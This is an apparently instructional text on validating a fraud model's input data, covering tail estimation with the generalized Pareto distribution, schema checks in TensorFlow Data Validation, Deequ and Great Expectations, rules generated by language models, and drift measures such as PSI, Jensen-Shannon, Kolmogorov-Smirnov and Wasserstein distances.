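These answers depend heavily on the shape, which the team has to estimate from the few payments in the tail. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* gives the standard error of the estimated shape as (1 + ξ)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of values above the threshold. The table shows the effect of this error for an estimated shape of 0.3, with the scale held at 500 for simplicity.

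| Data used | Payments above 1,000 | Shape, two standard errors either way | Expected payments above 10,000, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 10,000 payments | 100 | 0.04 to 0.56 | 0.001 to 14 |
| One day | 1,000 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| One month | 30,000 | 0.285 to 0.315 | 1.7 to 2.4 |

The figures for a month are probably too optimistic, because they assume that all 30 days have the same distribution and that payments are independent. They also don't account for the choice of threshold. A threshold that is too low lets ordinary payments distort the estimate of the tail, and one that is too high leaves few payments to fit. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile. Belzile and Davison want at least 20 values above the threshold, and a smaller fraction of the data above it as the dataset grows. They add that most distributions pass gradually into their tails, so there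 is usually no single correct threshold.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways to choose the threshold, and tried most of them on 3,311 summer rainfall totals recorded in Padua between 1878 and 2016. The estimated shape ranged from 0.07 to 0.51, and the estimated 100-year rainfall from 48 to 348 millimetres. The methods that directly fitted the generalized Pareto distribution agreed much more closely on the 100-year rainfall, with estimates of 108 to 125 millimetres, although their shapes still ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. It therefore makes sense for the fraud team to repeat the fit at several thresholds and compare the predicted numbers of large payments, which are what it will use.

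*Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) warns that uncertainty in extrapolation "generally grows alarmingly" as the period in question extends further beyond the record. Engineers who set alarm limits by extrapolation also have limited evidence about the rarest events. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which proposes a statistic for monitoring data streams, uses peaks over threshold to set its limits and tests them at false-alarm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. It does not test rates too low to observe in the available data, where extrapolation would be most useful.

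### Impossible values, recording errors and true extremes

Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that outliers are not necessarily errors, and that analysts should investigate them instead of simply deleting them. For the fraud model, the team needs to distinguish three cases.

| Kind of value | Example | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | Account age of -1 | It contradicts the input's definition | Treat it as missing, find the source, and add a rule that rejects it |
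| Recording error | A payment of 45 euros recorded as 4,500 | It is possible, but another record of the same payment disagrees | Correct it from the other record, or keep it out of training data |
| True extreme | A customer buys a car for 30,000 euros | Other records confirm it | Keep it, and test how well the model scores such payments |

The distribution alone isn't enough to tell recording errors from true extremes. A payment wrongly recorded as 4,500 euros looks like the 20 or so genuine payments of similar size that day, so the team has to check it against another source, such as the merchant's receipt.

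Kang's slides list removing values more than two standard deviations from the mean as a common cleaning strategy. This is easy, but on payment amounts it would remove car purchases along with typing errors, and the model would then learn nothing about large payments, where a missed fraud costs the most. One data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed took the opposite view of outliers, saying that they are more likely to become classes of their own when the data is more diverse.

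A model can fail on a rare but valid case that people find easy. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a 2022 study, compared an AI system with 26 radiologists. On one pelvic X-ray, 96% of the radiologists recognised Paget's disease, a bone disorder, but the system classified the image as normal because its developers had not trained it to identify that disease. Cleaning the data would not have helped because the image was valid. The developers needed either to train the system on examples of the disease or to add a requirement that such images go to a person.

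### A requirement on the number of extreme payments

A hard cap on the amount would reject genuine extreme payments, so the team can instead set a requirement on how many payments exceed a limit. Payments should exceed this limit often enough to count but rarely enough for a change to be noticeable. The 99.99% quantile, 5,970 euros, is suitable because about 10 of a day's 100,000 payments should be above it. The month of training data contains about 300 such payments, so the team can check the average directly without extrapolating.

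If large payments arrive independently and at a constant average rate, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution. For an average of 10 a day, the chance of exactly *k* is e^(−10) × 10^*k*/*k*!. Adding up the chances for 25 and above gives about 0.00005, or one day in 21,000, so a day with 25 is surprising enough to investigate. So is a day with none, which is about as unlikely and might mean that a new form cuts off the last digit of large amounts. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) points out more generally that too many or too few alerts, compared with the expected number, indicate that the assumed distribution no longer fits the data.

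The requirement could read: "On a day with 100,000 payments, between 2 and 21 exceed 5,970 euros." Under the Poisson model, ordinary variation would violate it about once in 830 days. On busier days, the team should raise the expected number in proportion to the number of payments. This check complements comparisons of whole distributions, whose results may barely change with 15 extra payments among 100,000.

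The result depends on the average being right. If the team had estimated it from only three days, the true average could easily be 13, and a day with 25 or more would then occur about once in 500 days instead of once in 21,000.

Clustering causes larger errors. Suppose the large payments come from business customers who each settle five invoices at once, and two such customers appear on an average day. The average is still 10 payments, but the count reaches 25 whenever five or more of these customers appear, which happens about one day in 19. Belzile and Davison describe the traditional remedy of keeping only the largest value in each cluster. Similarly, the team could count customers with at least one large payment. The model also fails when the rate varies with the calendar. If large payments average 20 on the last working day of the month, 25 or more will occur on about one such day in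 six, so those days need their own limit.

### How a count of flagged values revealed the ozone hole

In the 1980s, a NASA satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements of atmospheric ozone a year. The software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units (the standard unit for the total ozone overhead) as a possible error. According to a popular story, it threw the low values away, so NASA missed the ozone hole over Antarctica. Pukelsheim (1990) asked NASA about this and published the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of its ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. McPeters wrote that the software never discarded data, and that the limit was reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983.

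In mid-1984, when the team processed the measurements from October 1983, the number of flagged values suddenly rose. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that the team noticed within hours and first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design lifetime. The team soon ruled out a fault in the instrument. Values outside the polar region were normal, according to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists. A single flagged measurement among 50 million would have meant little, but a cluster in one region was hard to attribute to random errors.

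The team then compared its data with a ground station at the South Pole, which incorrectly reported a normal 300 units because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The station's data for those months could not be corrected. The satellite team held back its result until new measurements from the station confirmed the low values in October 1984, and submitted a conference abstract that December. British scientists published their own discovery of the ozone loss in May 1985, before the conference took place.

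## Checking each batch against a schema

The fraud team can combine its list of requirements and its month of counts, which show what its payments normally look like, into a schema. A program then checks every batch against the schema. Breck and colleagues built such a program at Google, where hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. Its public version is a free tool called TensorFlow Data Validation.

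### From statistics to an alert

The program computes statistics for each input, such as the share of records that contain it and its lowest, highest, and most common values. It then compares these statistics with the schema without going back to the individual records, so the comparison is quick even for a huge batch.

Nobody has to write the schema from scratch, because the program infers a first version from the statistics of the training data. For the payments, it would notice that amounts are decimal numbers, that every payment has a currency, and that there are twelve currencies. TensorFlow's guide to the tool calls this version "best-effort" and expects users to review and change it. The program can't know that an account age of -1 is impossible, especially if the training data contains some, so the team adds a minimum of zero by hand. In the tool's format, the entry looks roughly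 like this:

```
feature {
  name: "account_age_days"
  type: INT
  presence { min_fraction: 0.9995 }
  value_count { min: 1  max: 1 }
  int_domain { min: 0 }
}
```

Each payment's account age must be a single whole number of zero or more, and at least 99.95% of payments must have one. This threshold matches the team's earlier decision to alert someone once 50 of a day's 100,000 payments are incomplete.

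| Input | Type | Present in at least | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Decimal number | 99.95% of payments | Zero or more |
| Currency | Text | 99.95% | Twelve codes, such as EUR and JPY |
| Account age | Whole number | 99.95% | Zero or more |
| Payments in the last hour | Whole number | 99.95% | Zero or more |

The team keeps the schema in the same version-control system as its code, so every change has a date and an author. The program raises an alert for each mismatch between a batch and the schema, and someone has to decide whether to fix the data or amend the schema.

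| Alert | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New column, "device type" | The payments team has started recording it | Add it to the schema as an input the model doesn't use yet |
| Unexpected currency "eur" in 4,000 payments | A new checkout page writes the code in small letters | Convert it to capitals and leave the schema alone |
| Unexpected currency "PLN" in 700 payments | The company has started selling in Poland | Add it to the schema, but use the backup rule until the model has learned from payments in zloty |
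| Lowest account age is -1 | The mobile app has a bug | Fix the app and keep these payments out of the training data |
| Hourly count present in only 98.5% of payments | The table of recent payments was unavailable for about 20 minutes | Score these payments with the backup model, and fill in the counts from the log before training |

The two currency alerts look the same but need opposite responses. Fast Forward Labs' *Two approaches for data validation in ML production* (2019) explains that Google's system also recommends changes to the schema, which users can accept with a click. This is convenient for the zloty, but accepting the change for "eur" would make the bug a valid thirteenth currency, and the model would keep scoring euro payments as if it had never seen their currency before.

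Breck and colleagues describe a similar fault at Google, in a product that collects feedback from app users. One input arrived in lower case in production but had capitals in the training data, because separate code prepared the two. When the team converted the training data to lower case, the model measurably improved.

### Three kinds of training-serving skew

Training data and production data can differ even when each satisfies the schema. Breck and colleagues divide this difference, called training-serving skew, into feature skew, distribution skew and scoring/serving skew.

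Feature skew means that a feature has different values for the same record in production and in the training data. For example, when the fraud model scores a payment, it can only use a count of the customer's earlier payments. Suppose the overnight job that builds the training data mistakenly also counts payments made in the hour after each payment. The first of a thief's twelve quick payments then has a count of 0 in production but 11 in the training data. The model learns to recognise the start of a burst from payments that won't have happened yet when it scores the first one in production.

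To find feature skew, Google's system matches production and training records by identifier (a key-join) and compares each input. If the amounts always agree but the hourly counts differ in 7,000 of 100,000 payments, the engineers know to inspect the code that computes the hourly counts. Comparing distributions would miss some of these errors. For example, if the overnight job gives each customer the account age of the next customer on the list, the distribution of ages barely changes, although almost every age is wrong. The key-join requires the company to log the exact values the model received, because recomputing them later may repeat the overnight job's mistake and hide the difference.

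In distribution skew, individual records may agree between the training and serving data, but the training data contains a different mix of them. Two common causes, according to TensorFlow's guide, are taking the training data from a different source and sampling it badly. For instance, if a sampling job kept only the first 20,000 payments after midnight, the model would be trained on night-time customers. Breck and colleagues measure this skew by the largest difference in any single value's share between the two datasets.

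Scoring/serving skew arises when a model scores many cases but people only learn the outcome for some of them. A video service might score a hundred videos and show a viewer ten, so it never learns whether the viewer would have liked the other ninety. With the fraud model, the highest-scoring payments go missing instead. Suppose it holds up 1,000 payments, including 160 of the day's 200 frauds, and the company leaves held payments out of the training data. The next model is trained on 99,000 payments with only 40 frauds, a rate of 0.04% instead of 0.2%, and the missing frauds are the ones that were easiest for the old model to detect. A schema check can't detect this, since every remaining record is valid. The company needs to investigate the held payments and put the results back into the training data.

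### Testing the training code with generated data

A schema can also expose mistakes in the code that trains the model. Suppose the code takes the logarithm of each amount. The schema allows an amount of zero, which some merchants use to check that a card works, but last month's payments included none. The first zero will produce minus infinity, which may stop the training or damage the model without raising an error.

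To catch this in advance, Google's system generates random records that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them for a few steps. If the code crashes, it relies on something that the schema doesn't guarantee. The team can then forbid amounts of zero in the schema or change the code, for example by adding one to each amount before taking the logarithm. The test can find the problem months before a zero appears in the real data.

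This method requires running code repeatedly on made-up data. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) object in *PrismaDV* that companies often can't do this, because their code has effects elsewhere, such as sending emails to customers. The method can also miss assumptions about a whole batch. The paper gives the example of a program that divides each revenue figure by the batch's standard deviation, and so fails when all the figures are equal. Random records would rarely reveal this, because random figures are almost never all equal.

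### The evidence from Google

Breck and colleagues studied more than 700 of Google's machine-learning pipelines and found that most of the schemas had been revised five times or fewer. This suggests that a schema takes little work to maintain, although an ignored schema would also have few revisions.

Over 30 days, columns missing from the schema triggered alerts in 10% of pipelines, and inputs present in too few records triggered them in 3%. The paper counts the first problem as fixed in 65% of cases and the second in 82%, but "fixed" only means that the alerts stopped. That can happen because someone repaired the data, added the column to the schema, lowered the minimum share of records or turned the check off. Adding a harmless new column to the schema is the right response, but lowering the minimum for an input that has started to go missing would hide the fault and still count as a fix.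 The measure can also undercount fixes, because a team that deals with one new column and then receives another will keep getting the same type of alert.

The percentages are also based on fairly small numbers. Three percent of 700 pipelines is 21, and 82% of 21 is about 17, so the 82% figure has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. The difference between 82% and 65% could be due to chance.

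Better evidence comes from Google Play. The store's team used the system to compare training data with production logs and found a few inputs that were always present in training but always missing in production. In an experiment on live users, removing this skew raised the rate of app installs from the store's main page by 2%. This fault was apparently different from the stale table that Zinkevich describes, although repairing that table brought the same gain. In another case, a team was moving its model to a new platform when the checks found that many training records lacked some inputs. The team traced the problem to a bug in the code that generated the data.

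All of this is Google's account of its own system, and it dates from 2019 or earlier. The public tool still works, but *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, March 2026) announced that work on it and several related tools would be limited to security and bug fixes, compatibility updates and critical fixes from outside contributors. The compatibility table for *TFX*, the larger TensorFlow platform that includes the tool, lists version 1.21.0 for use with TensorFlow 2.21. A company that already depends on the tool has no urgent reason to switch, but one choosing a tool today should probably not expect new features from it.

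### Deequ and Great Expectations

Two other free tools, Deequ and Great Expectations, don't depend on TensorFlow. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, present Deequ, which Amazon developed. They call its checks "unit tests" for data, after the short programs that software engineers write to test other programs. In Great Expectations, a Python tool, the checks are called expectations. The fraud team's requirement that account age be zero or more in at least 99.9% of payments takes about one line in either:

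```
Deequ:
.satisfies("account_age_days >= 0", "valid age", _ >= 0.999)

Great Expectations:
ExpectColumnValuesToBeBetween(
    column="account_age_days", min_value=0, mostly=0.999)
```

Both versions tolerate up to 100 bad ages in a day's 100,000 payments. The minimum in the earlier schema has no such tolerance, because the program compares it with the lowest value in the batch, so a single -1 raises an alert. In TensorFlow's list of anomaly types, an integer input that should only be 0 or 1 likewise raises an alert if its highest value exceeds 1.

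Deequ can also apply a rule to selected records. This covers the requirement that the hourly count be at least 1 whenever the log shows an earlier payment within the hour, which the small schema above can't express. Deequ works out which statistics the rules need and computes as many as possible in one pass over the data. It can also save intermediate results, so adding a new day to a year of data doesn't require rereading the year. Engineers can give a rule two levels of severity. In one of Schelter and colleagues' examples, Deequ issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past mean, and an error if it is more than four.

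Deequ runs on Apache Spark, a system that spreads large computations over many machines. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (2026) notes that Great Expectations can use Spark or an ordinary database and produces web pages showing the results. For 100,000 payments a day, the speed of either tool hardly matters, but the web pages might be useful if the owner of a requirement doesn't program.

The tools differ more in how they suggest rules. Deequ examines a sample and applies simple heuristics. If a column has no missing values, it suggests a rule that none may be missing. If some are missing, it estimates a range for the share present and suggests the lower end as the minimum. If the column has only a few distinct values, it suggests allowing only those.

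Schelter and colleagues tested these suggestions by generating them from 10% of a dataset and checking them on the rest. Every suggestion held on Reddit comments, but two failed on data from 5,180 Twitter users. The suggested list of languages covered 99.1% of the remaining users but left out rare languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. Deequ also suggested that no two users should have posted the same number of messages, but only 64% of the values were unique. The researchers had trained a second model to predict from a column's name whether its values should be unique. It rejected the rule about message counts, but it also rejected a correct rule about screen names.

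The failed language rule was still useful because it led the researchers to find the same language written as both "en-gb" and "en-GB". The payment company had the same problem with its euros.

Chen and colleagues write that Great Expectations can't automatically generate tests from data, though its maker has announced an AI feature for the paid online version. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) mentions similar AI help in Great Expectations and Soda, another tool, but says that people still have to translate their requirements into executable checks.

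### Generating rules with language models

PrismaDV, Chen and colleagues' system, uses a language model to read the code that will process the data. It identifies which columns the code uses, infers what must be true of them for the code to work, and writes Deequ rules to check this. For example, if the code emails every customer with a completed booking, then every completed booking needs an email address, a rule that heuristics applied to one column at a time would not suggest.

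The researchers tested it on 60 programs, each with 25 batches to which they had added errors. Each error harmed some programs but not others. It counted as a false alarm if a method rejected a batch that the program could handle, and as a miss if the method accepted a batch that made the program crash or give wrong results.

| Source of the rules | False alarms in 827 harmless cases | Misses in 673 harmful cases |
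|---|---|---|
| Deequ's suggestions | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation's inferred schema | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| GPT-5, given the code and two examples | 636 (77%) | 59 (9%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |

PrismaDV raises far fewer false alarms but misses almost half of the harmful cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. A payment company that loses money every day its fraud model is wrong might accept more false alarms to miss fewer harmful cases. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5, PrismaDV had 276 false alarms and 140 misses, which is probably a better balance for many teams.

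The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older tools. Every batch contained real errors, so many of Deequ's "false" alarms pointed to real faults that did not affect the particular program being tested. The researchers also used the suggested rules unedited, while both Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation expect a person to review them. A language model helped to write the 60 programs and their assumptions, and production code may be messier. Still, the results are good evidence against switching on inferred rules without reading them, and one of the researchers is Schelter, who led the work on Deequ. A later demonstration, *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), lets users trace each generated rule back to the lines of code behind it, which should make the rules easier to review. It can also write the rules for Great Expectations.

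*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates new rules after a bad record causes a failure. The system prompts a language model to write Great Expectations rules that would have caught the record. It discards rules that don't run or don't catch the original error, then uses a test dataset to choose a small set of the rest. Ordinary software applies the chosen rules, which is cheaper than passing every record through a language model and limits how much personal data the model receives.

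The three models in the study were small enough to run on the researchers' own computers. On average, between 61% and 93% of the rules the models wrote could run. The working rules had an average F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alerts that are correct, and equals 1 if both are perfect. Rules for unwanted extra text in a field scored 0.87, but rules for contradictions between fields, such as a city and postal code that don't match, scored 0.4. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the final rules caught at least half of the bad records in four of the five datasets. On the fifth, which contained tax records, allowing six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to nearly 100%.

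*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) reports F1 scores from 0.59 to 1.00 on ten datasets, also using rules that a language model wrote. Its method usually beat the alternatives, but on hospital records it scored 0.86 and an older method, ED2, scored 0.99. Newer and larger models would probably improve on all of these results, but someone would still have to supply information such as the company's opening in Poland next month.

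### Bounds that are too tight, out of date or too loose

A rule that fits past data exactly will fail on future data even if nothing changes. Suppose the team sets the highest allowed amount to the largest payment of the past 30 days. If all days are alike, the largest payment in a 60-day period is equally likely to fall on any of those days, so there is a 50% chance that this one bound causes at least one false alarm in the next 30 days. A team that set such bounds on 200 inputs would get false alarms constantly.

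Some bounds become outdated predictably. If the oldest account in the training data was 2,600 days old and the schema allows nothing older, the check will fail the next time that customer pays. A better limit is the number of days since the company opened, which the program can recalculate every morning. Prices, product ranges and customer habits change less regularly, so somebody has to review those bounds or let a program adjust them to recent batches. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of such a program at Meta after fixed thresholds had caused trouble there.

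People who receive many false alarms tend to loosen the rules, and each change can look reasonable. After the 20-minute outage, the team might lower the required share of hourly counts from 99.95% to 98.5% to clear the alert. Outages of that length will then never trigger it again, and the team may be tempted to lower the share again after a longer one. Similarly, if someone raises the bound on amounts to admit a payment of 4.5 million euros that was really 45,000, the bound is unlikely to catch anything afterwards. The team can guard against this by requiring a written reason and a second person's approval for every change that loosens a rule, and by allowing exceptions that expire.

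Bounds on individual values can't catch a wrong value that is still possible, such as the 45-euro payment recorded as 4,500 or the account ages that were ten days too low. The zeros from the failed lookups are allowed too, but they change the batch as a whole by raising the share of zeros in the hourly count from about 90% to 95%. The team could add a rule that zeros make up at most 92% of the counts, but it would have to think of such a rule for every value of every input.

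## Measuring change in one input at a time

The fraud team can compare an input's distribution in today's batch with its distribution in the reference data, reduce the difference to one number, and set a limit on that number. The team then doesn't have to write a rule for every value of every input. Several measures of this difference are in common use, and they react very differently to rare categories and to huge values. Some popular limits make sense only for certain sample sizes.

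Suppose the team sorts payments into euros, dollars, pounds and the other nine currencies. Category *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the reference data and a share *q*ᵢ of today's payments.

| Currency | Reference share, *p* | Today's share, *q* | Change | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 50% | 45% | −5 points | 0.0053 |
| Dollars | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Pounds | 15% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
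| Others | 5% | 10% | +5 points | 0.0347 |

### The largest change in any share

The simplest measure is the largest difference between a value's two shares:

largest change = max |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

Here the largest change is 5 percentage points. Breck and colleagues chose this measure for Google's system because people can understand and set a limit such as "no value's share may change by more than 1 point" without knowing any statistics. The calculation also identifies the value that changed most, which gives the team a place to start looking. When half the lookups of recent payments fail, for instance, the value that changes most is an hourly count of zero.

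The measure suits inputs with a limited list of values, such as currencies or small counts. It doesn't suit amounts recorded to the cent, because almost every exact amount is rare and no single share can change much. It can also miss changes in rare categories. If a currency's share of payments grows ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, the change is still under a limit of 1 percentage point.

Dividing each change by the reference share would catch it, because the other currencies in the table would then show a change of 100% and euros only 10%. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) warns that this version tends to raise alarms about inputs with many small groups. A currency that normally has two payments a day will often have four, which would count as a change of about 100%.

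### The Population Stability Index and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Banks commonly monitor their credit models with the Population Stability Index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Each category's term multiplies the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one. The two factors always have the same sign, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. In the example, the other currencies contribute 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.0347, of the total PSI of 0.040. The shares of euros and the other currencies both changed by 5 points, but the other currencies account for 87% of the PSI because their share doubled.

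Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the customary limits for the population stability index to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, give the usual wording: a value below 0.10 is a "little change", 0.10 to 0.25 is a "moderate change", and anything higher is a "significant change, action required". The limits vary somewhat; for example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

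By these limits, the currencies have changed little, and so have the hourly counts after half the lookups fail, with a PSI of only 0.037. The advertising campaign raised new accounts from 10% to 40% of payments, which gives a PSI of 0.54 although nothing is broken. A team that used a limit of 0.10 for every input would investigate the campaign and miss the failed lookups.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each set of data with an equal mixture of the two. If *m*ᵢ is the average of *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, then

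JS = ½ Σ [*p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)]

If a coin toss decides whether we draw a payment from the reference data or today's batch, JS measures how much we can learn about the toss from the payment's currency. It is 0 if the shares are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if the two sets have no currency in common.

JS is 0.0049 for the currencies. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, show that JS is about one eighth of PSI when two distributions are close, so a limit of 0.10 on PSI corresponds to about 0.0125 on JS. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) describes JS as less sensitive than PSI, which has no upper bound and can be dominated by one small category. For small changes, however, the team can compensate for JS's lower values by lowering the limit.

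### Distances for ordered values

PSI and JS work on categories and ignore their order. If the team divides amounts into ranges, a payment that moves to the next range counts the same as one that moves from the bottom range to the top, provided the ranges hold equal shares of the payments.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance takes order into account. If *F*(*x*) is the share of values that are at most *x*, the distance is the largest gap between the two datasets' values of *F*:

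*D* = max over *x* of |*F*ref(*x*) − *F*prod(*x*)|

For the advertising campaign, *D* for account age is at least 30 points. Calculating *D* requires no ranges, so it is convenient for ages and amounts. It doesn't work for currencies, because they have no natural order. If two currencies each gain 5 points and two each lose 5, *D* is either 5 or 10 points, depending on the order in which they are listed.

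Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far the values have moved. For two datasets of equal size, the team sorts both, pairs the smallest value in one with the smallest in the other, and so on up to the largest. The distance is the average gap within the pairs. For datasets of any size, it is the area between the two curves:

*W* = ∫ |*F*ref(*x*) − *F*prod(*x*)| d*x*

*W* has the same unit as the input, so the distance between two sets of amounts is in euros.

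A few extreme values can change *W* a lot but *D* only slightly. The earlier bug recorded 10 of a day's 100,000 payments as a million euros each. Changing one payment can alter *F*(*x*) by at most 1/100,000 at any point, so *D* can't exceed the fraction of rows that changed, which here is 10/100,000, or 0.01 percentage points, however large the errors are. *W* is about 100 euros, because ten payments moved by almost a million euros each and the rest didn't move. It would also be 100 euros if every customer had spent 100 euros more.

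This makes *D* a poor guide to the tail, which is one reason to keep the separate limit on the daily number of very large payments. But an alarm based on *W* can depend on a single row. If someone enters a payment of 45,000 euros as 4.5 million, *W* rises by about 45 euros. Calculating *W* from the logarithms of the amounts would reduce the influence of such rows.

*W* is better than *D* at revealing a small shift that affects every row. When the accounts team corrects ages that were ten days too low, *D* may be only 2.5 points, but *W* is nearly 10 days, which is also a clue to the cause. Teams often divide *W* by the input's standard deviation so that one limit can apply to inputs with different units. If account ages have a standard deviation of 700 days, the result is 0.014, and a team using a limit of 0.05 would miss the correction.

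### Bins and empty categories

To calculate PSI or JS for an amount, the team must first divide the amounts into ranges, or bins. Bins of equal width work badly for skewed data. If each bin is 1,000 euros wide, the typical payment could double from 40 to 80 euros without any visible effect on either measure. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend bins that each contain the same number of reference values, and write that 10 to 20 bins are typical for credit risk.

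With ten such bins, each contains 10% of the reference payments. The top bin covers every amount above the 90th percentile, so PSI doesn't change if a payment in that bin goes from 3,000 euros to a million. The bottom bin for account age covers roughly the first 30 days. If a bug records all those accounts as 0 days old, a tenth of the payments have the wrong account age, but PSI stays at zero. *D* is nearly 10 points in that case, because it doesn't depend on bins.

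More bins would reveal more of these changes but leave fewer payments in each. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend an expected count of at least 5 in every bin, or 10 to be cautious, so that the usual statistical calculations are reliable. If a bin is too small, the team can merge it with its neighbour.

Equal-sized bins aren't always possible. *Harbormaster* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting anomalies in maritime data, uses the reference data's deciles as bin edges and drops repeated edges. Deciles are the values that split the data into tenths. The fraud model's hourly count is usually zero, so nearly all its deciles are zero too. This method would therefore leave two bins or even one instead of ten, depending on how the software handles ties. With a single bin, PSI is always zero. The team should instead treat the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as separate categories and group all higher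 counts together.

A category that is empty in one dataset causes the opposite problem, because PSI becomes infinite. This happens on the day the company starts selling in Poland, when 0.7% of payments are in zloty and the reference data has none. Software often avoids this by replacing a share of zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on that number.

| Value used in place of zero | The zloty's contribution to PSI |
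|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.029 |
| 0.000001 (used in *Harbormaster*) | 0.062 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.110 |

The same 700 payments can therefore score well below the customary limit of 0.10 or above it. JS doesn't require a replacement, because the mixture contains every currency that occurs in either dataset. The zloty adds 0.0024 to JS. A rule that rejects unknown currencies still detects the zloty better than any of these distances.

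### The size of a change and the evidence for it

All the measures so far give the same result whether 5% of the payments is 5 payments or 5,000. But the number of payments in a currency can easily double from 5 to 10 by chance, while it is very unlikely to double from 5,000 to 10,000 that way. A two-sample test takes this into account by calculating the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both datasets were random samples from the same distribution. This probability is the p-value, and people usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

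The standard test for categories is the chi-square test. For *n* reference payments and *m* production payments, the statistic is

χ² = *nm*/(*n* + *m*) × Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²/*s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the category's share of both datasets combined. Dividing by *s*ᵢ gives more weight to changes in rare categories. If nothing has changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *r* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *r* is the number of categories. One is subtracted because the last share follows from the others. With four categories, chance alone produces a value above 7.81 only 5% of the time.

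Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out how to test PSI the same way, and *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) builds on their result. When nothing has changed, *nm*/(*n* + *m*) × PSI approximately follows the same chi-square distribution, so the team can compare it with 7.81 too. The table applies both tests to the currency example.

| Payments in each sample | PSI | *nm*/(*n* + *m*) × PSI | Chi-square statistic | p-value |
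|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 2.0 | 1.9 | about 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 20 | 19 | about 0.0002 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 1,996 | 1,930 | practically 0 |

The change is the same size in every row, but the evidence that it isn't due to chance gets much stronger as the samples grow. The change becomes significant at about 390 payments in each sample. With 100 in each, the non-significant result doesn't show that the shares have stayed the same, because a real change of this size would be significant only about one time in five.

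The factor *nm*/(*n* + *m*) is easy to get wrong. Using *m* alone does no harm if the reference dataset is far larger than the batch, because the factor is then close to *m*. If the two are the same size, using *m* alone doubles the statistic, which raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 32% in Ba's simulations with five categories.

The team can test JS in a similar way after multiplying it by 8. Karasan and Hekimoğlu compared the tests on samples of 200, where the PSI test detected a change in 32% of simulations and the JS test in 27%. At that sample size, however, the PSI test also raised false alarms up to 6.1% of the time, compared with about 4.3% for JS, which probably explains part of its higher detection rate. They recommend samples of at least 400 for these tests.

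### Why large samples make almost everything significant

The payment company has the opposite problem. It compares 100,000 new payments a day with 3 million reference payments, so any PSI above 0.00008 across the four currency groups is statistically significant. The usual limit of 0.10 is more than 1,200 times higher.

A statistical test on a large dataset can detect very small changes. Breck and colleagues replaced 10,000 of 100 million data points, which can't change any value's share by more than 0.01 percentage points, and a chi-square test at the 1% level detected a difference in 7 of 10 trials. Suppose all the replacements have the same value, which normally makes up 5% of the data. Its count is about 5 million with a standard deviation of about 2,200, so the roughly 9,500 additional cases raise the count by more than four standard deviations. The distribution has changed, but a team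 that received such alerts would rarely find anything worth fixing.

du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 bank customers, half of them men and half women. If the split changes to 50.5% and 49.5%, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has a p-value of 0.15%, which is significant by any usual standard. They recommend an effect size instead, a measure that doesn't grow with the number of rows. Theirs divides the change in a share by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives 0.01 here. By a common rule, an effect size matters in practice if it exceeds 0.3.

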